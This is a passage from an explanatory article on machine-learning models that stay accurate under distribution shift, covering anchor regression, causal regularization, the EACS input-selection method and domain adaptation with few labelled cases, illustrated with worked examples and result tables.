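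the sum, over environments, of [variance of the errors + γ × (average error)²]

With γ = 1, the bracket is the mean squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. A higher γ adds a penalty for predictions that are too high in some environments and too low in others.

Suppose the ice-cream company has data from two kinds of town. In one, the bins contain 1 more wrapper than expected from sales, and in the other they contain 1 fewer. The best weight on wrappers is then 1/(2 + γ), and temperature gets the rest. The table shows the mean squared error in a new town where the wrapper count is off by a larger or smaller amount.

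| γ | Weight on wrappers | Count off by 1 | Off by 3 | Off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| No limit (temperature only) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The setting of 8 loses some accuracy when little changes, but it is the best of the three when the count is off by 3. In general, anchor regression gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the training data, which is about 2.8 times here. It can't protect against kinds of shift that were absent from the training environments. If cleaners had treated the bins the same way in every town, the average errors would give no reason to reduce the weight on wrappers.

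The developer still has to decide how large a shift to prepare for. Cross-validation is little help if future shifts may be larger than past ones. When Zuo and Wang used it to set γ for predicting bicycle rentals, they got 1 every time, which makes the model ordinary regression.

As a simpler compromise, *Causal Regularization* (2019) proposes that developers who want a causal model shrink its weights more than they would to get the best cross-validation score. A hidden confounder affects the test cases in the same way as the training cases, so cross-validation can't detect the part of a weight that is due to confounding. With the lasso, a heavier penalty also tends to leave fewer inputs, so it fits both the advice to use causes and the advice to use fewer inputs. But the penalty shrinks true effects along with false ones, and the remaining inputs may not be causes. The proposal also rests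 on assumptions that the paper describes as oversimplified.

Designers can also use causal knowledge to build new inputs instead of removing old ones. *CAFE* (2026) tests a program that does this on US census data, with shifts such as training in California and testing in Texas. Across three shifts, F1 scores fell by 4.9% to 8.6% with the program's inputs, compared with 13.2% to 17.7% with the original inputs and 22.1% to 50.9% with inputs that a rival program built from correlations. This is some of the better evidence for causal guidance, but a smaller drop doesn't guarantee a higher score. A model that falls 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57, still scores lower than one that falls 15%, from 0.80 to 0.68.

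### Choosing the inputs again in each setting

Zuo and Wang's own method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), decides in each new setting whether to trust a proxy. ("Covariate" is another word for input.) The basic version has four steps:

1. Pool the data from all training environments and fit one model for each candidate list of inputs.
2. Measure the error of each of these models in each training environment.
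3. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to predict which list will do best from a summary of the inputs, such as their averages, variances and correlations.
4. In a new environment, compute the same summary and use the list that the selector chooses.

The last step doesn't require any outcomes from the new environment. In the chess example, the variance of attendance is normally 2 higher than the variance of tutoring. Extra noise in attendance widens this gap, and with the fixed weights above, the proxy makes predictions worse once the gap exceeds 4. A school could check the gap before anybody sits the exam.

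Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the inputs alone what has changed. Attendance becomes more variable by the same amount if pizza attracts random pupils or if pupils' abilities become more varied. Suppose the added variance is 4. If pizza is the cause, dropping chess is right, because the error is 2 without it and 2.5 with it. If abilities have become more varied, dropping chess is a serious mistake, because the error is 6 without it and 2.5 with it. The inputs look identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the inputs can choose correctly every time.

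Zuo and Wang tested EACS on two real datasets. One covers hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather inputs and each day as an environment. The other covers income, using census data with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. They also tried a contextual model, which adjusts every weight to the new setting instead of only choosing the inputs. The table gives mean squared errors, which can be compared only within a column.

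| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
| Ordinary regression | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual model | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

EACS had 3.7% less error than ordinary regression for bicycles but only 0.4% less for income, and the income difference is small compared with the variation between groups of states. Invariant causal prediction did worst for bicycles because it selected no inputs and so predicted the average every time. Zuo and Wang couldn't run it on the census data, which have 590 columns, so the income results don't include a model restricted to causes.

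The contextual model had the lowest error on both datasets, but its flexibility can lead to large errors. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary with a fixed one, its error on income rose to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

The basic version of EACS is also easier to read, because a person can inspect its handful of fixed models and the rule for choosing between them. For the census data, Zuo and Wang used a version in which neural networks compute a weight for each of the 590 columns. The 0.4% improvement on that data therefore came from a model that few people could follow.

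### A few outcomes from the new setting

Developers often have some labelled cases from the place where they plan to use a model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies when causal knowledge still helps in that situation.

In one example, a developer wants to diagnose skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones from the original dataset. The data include two causes of the disease and two symptoms. The first symptom looks different on different skin tones, so the developer drops it. The second may or may not have changed. That leaves two models, one with only the causes and one that adds the second symptom. The developer trains both on the large original dataset and uses the few cases from the new population to choose between them.

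Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, that whether this works depends on the gap between the candidates' errors in the new setting. With n labelled cases and M candidates, no method can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge unless the gap is at least a constant multiple of log(M)/n. With four times as many cases, a method can therefore exploit a gap a quarter as large. Simple cross-validation may need a gap proportional to 1/√n, which four times as many cases would only halve.

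Under the right conditions, causal knowledge can greatly reduce the number of cases a developer needs from the new setting. A developer who uses only those cases needs a number proportional to d/ε to get within a small error ε of the best linear model with d inputs. With causal knowledge and enough original data, a number proportional to d can be enough. For 20 inputs and an ε of 0.01, d/ε is 2,000 and d is 20, before multiplying by constants that could be large. Bigger shifts between settings tend to produce bigger gaps between the candidate models, so causal knowledge is most useful when a lot has changed.

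### Which inputs to keep

A developer with data from several environments, such as eight hospitals, should start by cross-validating with one whole environment held out each time instead of random cases. The developer can then compare a model built on causes with an equally short one built on the best predictors, a comparison that the 16 tasks didn't include. This gives a fair idea of how each model would do at a similar ninth hospital, but not of how it would do after a change that none of the eight has experienced.

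Keeping non-causal inputs is sensible if the new settings resemble the old ones and someone will notice when the model goes wrong and retrain it. Forecasting demand for rental bicycles is a good example, since a bad forecast does little harm and the true number of rentals is known the next day.

A developer who knows that a particular link is about to break need only remove or repair that one input, which doesn't require a complete causal graph. Nastl and Hardt describe models trained on raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 hospital records, which became much less accurate after the hospital's information system changed in 2008. The models remained surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one input. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may support causal modelling if the concepts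 reflect causes. The models may also have remained accurate simply because the grouped inputs meant the same thing before and after the change.

Restricting a model to causes makes most sense when the data include nearly all the important causes, future changes could be large and hard to foresee, and a single failure would be very harmful. A roller coaster's height requirement roughly fits this description, although height doesn't account for children who climb out. Anchor regression or EACS is worth trying when the developer has data from many varied environments and expects more of the same kinds of change. If people will use the predictions to choose a treatment, as with the asthma rule, accuracy in a new setting is not enough.
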